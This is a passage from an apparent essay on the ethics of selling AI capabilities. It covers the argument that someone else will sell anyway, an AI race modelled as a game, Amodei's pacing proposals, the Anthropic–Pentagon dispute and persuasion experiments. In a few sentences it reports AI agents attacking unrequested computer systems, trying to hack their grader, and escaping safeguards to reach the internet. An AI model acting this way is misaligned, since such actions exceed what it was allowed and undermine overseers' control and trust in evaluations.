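| Harm to individuals | Uncertain: it may comfort them or replace human company | Usually small for each voter |
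| Harm to society | Low at first, but higher if many people withdraw from each other | High if money buys hidden influence over elections |

The companion scores worst on vulnerability. Once the widower has told it about his marriage, the supplier could double the price and he might still pay, because nobody else knows those stories. More income would not cure his loneliness. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that overusing chatbots affects people's social lives and companionship. But most of these problems call for a better product. The supplier could explain the companion's limits plainly, fix the price in advance and let him take his conversations elsewhere. Refusing to sell any companion would deprive people who benefit from one and have nobody else to talk to.

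Both parties to the sale of the persuasion service are well informed and neither is desperate, but most of the people it affects are outside the deal. Suppose one candidate would win an election by 505,000 votes to 495,000. The other candidate's campaign hires the service, 6,000 voters switch sides, and that candidate wins by 501,000 to 499,000. The other 994,000 voters get a different government although their own votes have not changed, and so do the country's children, who cannot vote. The campaign's freedom to buy gives none of these people a reason to accept the sale.

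An honest canvasser could have the same effect, and democracy depends on people trying to persuade each other. But opponents cannot answer thousands of private messages that they never see, as they could a public argument. A voter who sells a vote at least knows about it and gets paid, while someone the service manipulates gets nothing and may think the new opinion came from careful reflection.

Brennan and Jaworski's principle does not justify the covert service either. If it would be wrong for a volunteer to manipulate voters for free, charging for it does not make it right. Their view and Satz's differ more over an honest, clearly labelled service that only rich campaigns can afford. Satz has reason to object because wealth would buy political influence. Brennan and Jaworski could reply that the supplier should change the terms, perhaps by offering every candidate the same service at a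 price they can all afford.

### Choices that a product has shaped

The case for selling is strongest when informed adults buy something for their own benefit and can undo its effects. An adult who wants software to plan her meals or criticise her novel meets these conditions, and so does a widower with an AI companion, as long as he can leave it without much difficulty. A company that refused to sell to them would be substituting its taste for theirs.

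The case is weakest for products that interfere with the choices it relies on. Mill thought people should warn an adult about an ordinary danger and then let him decide, unless he was delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Brennan and Jaworski likewise say nobody should sell a baseball bat to someone in a murderous rage. By the same reasoning, the woman's purchase at three in the morning is weak evidence that she wanted a coat, and it hardly meets Friedman's condition that a trade be voluntary and informed. Benjamin Barber, replying to Brennan and Jaworski in Cato Unbound, argued that such hidden power lets people think they are acting freely.

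Mill also denied that people could sell themselves into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give up freedom. Satz doubts this argument, since every contract limits what someone may do later. Her point that people have to learn to weigh alternatives, with help from others, is more useful for thinking about AI. Anyone who values free choice therefore has reason to protect the ability to choose, including from products that people buy willingly.

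Critics could abuse this reasoning by claiming that every popular product they dislike has corrupted its buyers. A fairer test is whether customers would still choose the product if they were rested and knew how it worked. In his first month, the widower would probably still choose the companion under those conditions. If it then learned to sound hurt whenever he mentioned cancelling, his renewals would become steadily weaker evidence that he wanted to keep it.

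## The argument that someone else will sell it anyway

Suppose the supplier of the AI sales assistant agrees that the software wrongs shoppers and is about to drop it. Then its sales director mentions that a competitor is building the same thing and will have it in shops by spring. The woman who cannot sleep will get her offer at three in the morning either way, so the only thing left to settle is who earns the money. The sales director doesn't have to dispute any of the moral objections to the product. The argument runs as follows:

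1. If the supplier refuses, a rival will supply the same capability.
2. Shoppers will therefore suffer the same harm whether or not the supplier refuses.
3. Refusing costs the supplier money, and it may hand customers and influence to a company with lower standards.
4. Nobody has to make a sacrifice that prevents no harm.
5. The supplier may therefore sell, and perhaps should if the rival would be worse.

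The argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would supply the same thing if one refused to. Its first two steps are claims about consequences, which evidence about the rival can support or refute. It doesn't follow from them that a supplier does nothing wrong by selling what others would have sold, though people often draw that conclusion. A hired killer who knows that the client has another killer in mind may be right that the victim will die anyway, but he is still a murderer. Weizenbaum thought it immoral to build something on the excuse that someone else would build it anyway.

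### Glover's chemical-weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), published in Polish in the journal *Etyka* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them, because someone else will if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument could defend almost any wrong, even working as a torturer, since someone else is always willing to take the job. But he believes that consequences decide what is right, so he can't dismiss the scientist's reasoning just because it is repellent.

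He first deals with a related excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Every plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go hungry again, although no villager would notice what any single bandit took. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to every villager, which adds up to one lunch. The same reasoning applies to a supplier that takes a tiny amount from each of ten million shoppers. But it doesn't refute the sales director's argument, because if one bandit stays home and another takes his place, the villagers are just as hungry.

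Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover draws on David Lyons's argument that a full description of the act must mention that a replacement is waiting. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone with a ready replacement took such jobs, and the answer is the same as before.

Glover is more hopeful about arguments from side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful research elsewhere, and can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job, the rival who lost out would only complain about the shortage of posts, which would not have that effect. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he may get used to deceiving people. Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency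 because others are selling it. A few refusals could start a spiral among AI engineers, but it is hard to know in advance how many would be needed.

Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job. In that case, Glover thinks the scientist should take it.

### Williams's chemist

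Bernard Williams disagreed in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, a chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and their small children suffer for it. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably advance the research faster than George would.

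If only the total outcome matters, George should obviously accept the job, because his family gains and the weapons take longer to develop. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, because George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Williams argues that requiring George to set it aside whenever other people's plans make that useful is an attack on his integrity, and that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. This reply doesn't depend on the outcome, so it would still apply if someone else were certain to take the job immediately.

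Williams didn't think integrity should always come first. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should, but he didn't think the answer was obvious.

Glover calls the idea behind such refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may be harmed when someone refuses in order to keep their own hands clean. He recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a burning lake by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off because it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover also suspects that people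 confuse admiring someone's character with thinking the person acted rightly.

His objection is powerful in Jim's case, where nineteen people would die because Jim refused, but much weaker against the sales assistant's supplier. If shoppers would get the same treatment from a rival, the supplier's refusal does them no harm, and only the supplier loses by it. So if the sales director is right that the choice makes no difference to shoppers, the supplier is free to act on its conscience. That changes only if the rival's version would be worse.

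George also refused as an individual. A company's engineers can do the same, at the risk of their own jobs, but a director who refuses on the company's behalf is mostly giving up the shareholders' money.

### How much a refusal prevents

The claim about consequences is a matter of degree, which a made-up example makes clear. Suppose a capability does 100 units of harm a year for five years, or 500 in all. If the first company refuses, there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will supply the same thing six months later. In the other 20 per cent of cases nobody supplies it and the refusal averts all 500 units. When the rival does step in, the refusal still averts the 50 units that the first six months would have brought. The expected harm averted is

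0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 50 = 140.

So a refusal that will probably fail to keep the product off the market still prevents 28 per cent of the harm. It makes no difference only if the replacement is certain and immediate. The table shows how the percentage changes under different assumptions.

| Chance that a rival supplies it | Rival's delay | Rival's harm per year | Harm averted, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
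| 100% | None | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | Six months | 100 | 140 |
| 60% | Six months | 100 | 230 |
| 95% | Six months | 100 | 72.5 |
| 80% | Six months | 130 | 32 |

The last row covers the worry that refusing to sell hands the market to someone worse. Refusing still does some good on average when the rival's product is 30 per cent more harmful, and does net damage only when it is about 39 per cent more harmful or worse. A company that sells because its competitors are less scrupulous should therefore be able to say how its own version is less harmful. It can't use this defence if it sells the same assistant with the same timing.

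The calculation assumes that the harm ends on a fixed date, for instance because a law takes effect or people learn to protect themselves. If the delay only moves the same five years of harm later, the 40 units from the delay no longer count and the refusal averts 100.

### How a refusal changes what rivals do

The 80 per cent chance can change, because the rival is also watching the first company. If the refusal embarrasses the rival or makes its engineers reluctant to do the work, the chance might fall to 60 per cent, which would raise the harm averted to 230 units. A refusal can also show legislators that a business can manage without the product, which makes it harder for others to call a ban impossible.

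But withholding a capability can also make it more likely that someone else will sell it. A rival that was hesitating to enter a crowded market may enter if it can have the market to itself. The engineers who wanted to build the product may leave and build it elsewhere. If the supplier announces that it has found a way to raise sales by a fifth but considers it immoral, every competitor learns that the method works. The supplier could give away less by explaining what kind of product it won't sell and keeping the results private.

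### The race as a game

Companies often describe themselves as trapped in a race, and a simple game shows how such a trap would work. Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to withhold a capability or sell it. In each pair of numbers, A's result comes first, and higher is better for the firm.

| | B holds back | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A sells** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

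Both firms would rather neither sold than both did, perhaps because competition would reduce profits and customers would stop trusting either of them. But whatever B does, A does better by selling. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B sells. B is in the same position, so both sell and get 2. Each can then truthfully say that the other was going to sell anyway, although each was selling only for the same reason.

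Many people who work in AI describe their industry this way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

Several things can change the game:

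- **Law.** A fine of 2 for selling makes holding back the better choice whatever the other firm does. If regulators catch only half the sellers, though, the average fine is 1, which merely cancels the gain, so the fine has to be larger.
- **Verification.** Inspectors make it more likely that a firm gets caught. They also let each firm see that the other is keeping its word.
- **Agreements.** A promise alone leaves the numbers as they were. It needs penalties or inspectors behind it, and competition law may forbid rivals to make it at all.
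- **Reputation.** If the firms play every year and a breach ends the cooperation, a cheat gains 1 once and then loses 1 every year. Holding back pays for any firm that values next year's results at more than half of this year's.

Reputation does little to deter a breach that nobody can see, and the sales assistant's timing is hard to see from outside. It also does little to deter a firm that expects to win the race outright and never need its rivals' cooperation again.

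Glover discusses whether it is unfair to leave the work to others. Someone who stops pushing a stalled car makes the rest push harder, but someone who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on his article, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. A firm that sells while its rival holds back is like the person who stops pushing, because it takes the rival's customers and makes restraint more expensive. A company that really wants joint restraint has good reason to support a law that binds every company, including itself, regardless of who should write it.

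### Amodei's reasons for staying in the race

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the argument about AI as a whole. He wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but he also thought that building it too fast was reckless. Anthropic responded by competing on safety to start what he calls a "race to the top".

In November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei explained how this is supposed to work. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the market then pushes others to copy it. This is different from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.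 In the worked example's terms, Anthropic is trying to lower the chance that a rival does the harmful thing. Amodei concedes that a leading company does more to raise others' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

By September, two things had persuaded Amodei that competing on safety was no longer enough. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside their offices almost like employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step,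 which supplies the verification that the game lacks.

The other two need partners. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

### How rivals responded

Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind also agreed, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Altman soon added that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

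This is some evidence for the race to the top, since a rival copied a specific and somewhat costly practice almost at once. But Altman also said pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI for weeks, so the company may already have been moving that way, and it had its own reasons to do so. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

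Rojas reports that Anthropic, which announced a six-week delay to pretraining on 30 November, also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

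Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman responded the same day with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They still defended commercial competition, partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power, and neither company has offered to stop competing.

Holding back may also hurt a company less than the argument assumes. Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and both companies say that slowing down hurts them competitively, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

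### How much the delay achieves

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that the delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the figure. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. In the worked example, postponing those capabilities by three days would avert less than one unit of harm out of 500. However, Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be worth more than the days gained.

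Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Researchers at and outside the AI Futures Project have used its models to estimate what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them as AI took over AI research:

| Policy | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
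| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay would be short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver should stop.

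Lifland also wants a pause, during which the United States would try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. So even a severe critic of Anthropic's pace accepts part of the replaceability argument, but only after the United States has seriously tried to change what China does.

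### Whether staying in makes the race worse

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attacks the strategy itself, arguing that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so pushes its rivals to do both. Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade because the "top" is badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can pull others upwards without being in the lead. If so, the need to set an example doesn't justify being first.

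Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with illustrative numbers. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. But this leaves out Mowshowitz's point that Anthropic's presence may make the others less careful. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first. If its presence lowers the others' chance of success from 60 to 50 per cent, the overall chance with Anthropic in the race is

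⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 50% = 60%,

which is exactly what it would be if Anthropic left. With any larger effect on its rivals, Anthropic would do more good by leaving. Nobody has measured that effect, and a company that believes itself safer than its competitors has an obvious motive to assume that it is small.

This dispute is about whether to build advanced AI at all, but a company can stay at the frontier and still refuse to sell the sales assistant, losing only the income from that product. The race to the top depends on such choices, because recruits have no reason to choose a company for a practice that all its competitors share.

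## The view that the public, not companies, should set the limits

Under Amodei's race to the top, each company's executives decide which practices are responsible and which products to hold back. Some critics agree that AI needs limits but deny that executives have the authority to choose them for everyone else, even if the executives would choose well.

### Why executives may lack the authority

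*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to let AI companies shape their own regulation, even if their leaders mean well. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, published it days after Amodei's September essay. The case is that executives have no mandate, have a conflict of interest, and can withdraw whatever they promise.

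Nobody elected the heads of AI companies, and the people affected by their decisions cannot vote them out. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that an equal vote matters because people disagree about how to arrange their shared life, and everyone's judgement tends to favour their own interests and background. If a few people's judgement settles the matter, the rest have reason to think that their interests count for less. An equal vote shows the losers that they still count as equals. Seth Lazar applies a similar standard to AI in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), where he argues that those who hold new forms of power must be entitled to hold it and must use it through proper procedures as well as for good ends.

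Until the public decides, a company has to either sell a capability or withhold it, and the objection that executives lack a public mandate applies to both choices. A company that sells a covert persuasion service to political campaigns, for example, makes a decision for millions of voters who had no say in it. An executive's lack of a mandate is therefore no reason to release a product.

Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but argues that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring its rivals to adopt tests that it already runs. This conflict of interest is a good reason for outsiders not to take a company's word for where the limits should be, though it doesn't show that Amodei's proposals are wrong.

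Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan for outside evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who did similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He is making a prediction about evaluators who had barely started work, but the incentives he describes are real.

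Finally, a company can withdraw its commitments. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals when they get in its way, and he quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Google decided for itself that thirteen days was long enough to hold back Gemini 4 Argon. A contract with penalties would make such promises harder to break, and paying evaluators with public money would reduce their conflict of interest. Neither would give executives a public mandate, so people who care most about that mandate will want the public to decide even if companies behave impeccably.

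AI companies sometimes say they also want the public to set the limits. In June 2026, when OpenAI welcomed President Trump's new order on AI, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026).

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, a company's limits conflicted with a government's wishes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military do some things that it forbade ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber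 operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical way to enforce these terms and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. He refused to allow this use until it is safe, and offered to help make the technology more reliable.

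Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. His objection resembles the one to the clothes shop's AI sales assistant, since a more accurate model would make the surveillance worse. In private emails to the Pentagon, he also raised the possibility of an ordinary fault, in which Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

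On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

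Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Hegseth had threatened most of these measures before Amodei refused, so the refusal is much stronger evidence than Google's thirteen-day hold that a company will risk a lot of money on moral grounds. The Pentagon, however, accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity.

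OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in what The Information published as his memo to staff. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests that they accepted his terms without much argument, though it does not reveal what their contracts allowed. The Pentagon evidently had other suppliers, which fits the argument from replaceability. Yet the refusal also won support from employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief in Anthropic's favour in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

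### What the courts have ruled

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation under one of the laws was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the decision a major victory for the company. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no notice or chance to respond.

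Lin also found that Hegseth had misapplied the law. It covers the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a military system, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

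On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to the Clearinghouse, the majority held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, calling AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In the San Francisco case, however, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason for singling the company out.

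On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

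The two courts were deciding what the government may do to Anthropic if it keeps its two limits. Neither told the company to give them up.

### A veto or an ordinary refusal

Trump and Hegseth saw Anthropic as overriding elected authority. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do with it.

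This would be a serious objection if officers had to ask Anthropic's permission during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had emailed Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company for any exception to the two limits. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits, and the company could not switch Claude off.

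The other interpretation is that Anthropic did what any seller may do. A caterer who won't serve alcohol doesn't control the wedding, because the couple can hire someone else. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors and offered to help it switch to another. Lin also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to pick a different supplier.

The facts fit this second account better. It is also doubtful that elected authorities had made the decision Anthropic was supposedly overriding. The Pentagon wanted permission for everything the law did not forbid, and Amodei objected that the law did not yet deal with AI surveillance. Voters had elected Trump, but Congress had never approved using AI to turn purchased data into profiles of Americans. Amodei's opinion about what the law should say has no special authority either, but he did not need any to decide what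 his company would sell.

### A lawsuit and an accord

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In their complaint, they object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable", and they quote warnings from the companies' own executives as evidence of the danger.

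The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the suit lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. No court had ruled on these claims when the nonprofits filed.

A judge has no commercial stake and can issue an order that the companies cannot revoke, so a successful suit would address two of the three grounds. It would do less about the third, the missing mandate. California's legislators passed a general law about business practices, and it is a stretch to say that in doing so they decided whether anyone may build superintelligence. Nobody elected the nonprofits either. Swenson notes that Congress has not yet regulated the technology, though this may change now that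 Democrats have won back control.

Six weeks earlier, Trump and six AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

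External audits would reduce the conflict of interest if the auditors were independent. But the accord creates no legal obligations, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a company that abandons it would face only some embarrassment. The accord has more of a mandate than a company policy because an elected president took part, but each company still decides what to build and sell.

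### Slow legislatures and interested governments

Legislatures are slow, and shops would go on exploiting their customers while the supplier of the sales assistant waited for a ban. Companies can also capture the process, so that officials serve the industry they oversee. Karpf warns of this risk, saying that AI companies want to shape their own regulation. If they succeed, the law will enforce the limits the companies prefer. Still, voters can remove legislators who write a bad law, which they can't do with a chief executive.

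A harder problem is that the government may itself want the dangerous capability. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep. Letting the Pentagon decide how much surveillance is acceptable would have let the customer set the limits on its own purchase. The problem is worse with manipulation, because a ruling party that used AI to shift opinions covertly before an election would be tampering with the source of its own authority. Christiano's argument for equal votes assumes that citizens form their own judgements. People who want the public to set the limits therefore need to say which institution they mean. A legislature or an independent court is a better choice than the agency that wants the tool, though the September ruling shows how far judges may defer to that agency when it cites national security.

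The last reply is that the duty not to do wrong does not depend on a law. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions, even legal ones. Doctors who refuse are not claiming the power to abolish the death penalty, and a doctor who took part could not defend it merely by saying that the legislature had allowed it. Similarly, the supplier of the sales assistant can support a law against such software and accept that elected representatives should write it, but in the meantime it still has to decide whether to exploit a woman who can't sleep.

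### Refusing for oneself and deciding for all

The legitimacy argument is therefore strong against companies that decide for everyone, but it has little force when a company decides only what it will do itself. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to buy from OpenAI and Congress free to legislate. The nonprofits, by contrast, are asking for an order that would bind five of the leading developers whether or not those developers agree, so it is right that the nonprofits have to persuade a court.

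When there are few sellers, refusing to sell can be hard to separate from setting policy. If every developer able to build a suitable model had kept Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon could not have bought what it wanted anywhere, and a handful of executives would in effect have set military policy, even though each company was refusing only for itself. That does not oblige any of them to sell, just as a doctor is not obliged to attend an execution just because all the others have declined. But the government may look for another solution, such as building its own model with public money and answering to Congress for how it uses it.

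A supplier can drop the sales assistant without anyone's permission. If it agreed with its competitors that none of them would sell one, each company would give up its own judgement in order to control what customers could get from the others. That agreement would set a rule for every shop, so it would need public authority. The antitrust exemption that Amodei requested would supply some of that authority, since elected officials would have to grant it and could take it away.

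## How far AI can move opinions or displace people's own judgement

Whoever sets the limits has to know how powerful these capabilities are. If an AI system persuades people no better than a leaflet does, withholding it achieves little. Weizenbaum's and Vallor's warnings are also much less compelling if people can rely on software for years without losing their judgement. Researchers have tested persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people, but the evidence on judgement is thinner and more indirect.

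### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 77,000 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Participants then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The team measured persuasion against a control group that had no such conversation.

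A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41 per cent further than a 200-word message written by the same model. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, shifted opinion less than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

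Personalising the argument added less than half a point on average. The models had people's starting views and, in some tests, details such as age and political party. The experiments did not test other kinds of information, such as data that shows a shop's AI sales assistant when a customer can't sleep.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to pick the best of at least a dozen drafts from the chatbot. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as one version of GPT-4o achieved. A large developer therefore can't be sure that withholding a persuasive model will keep the capability scarce.

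Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all the experiments, 81 per cent of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to argue with information, the share was 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

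The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs short of true ones.

### Debate champions and canvassers

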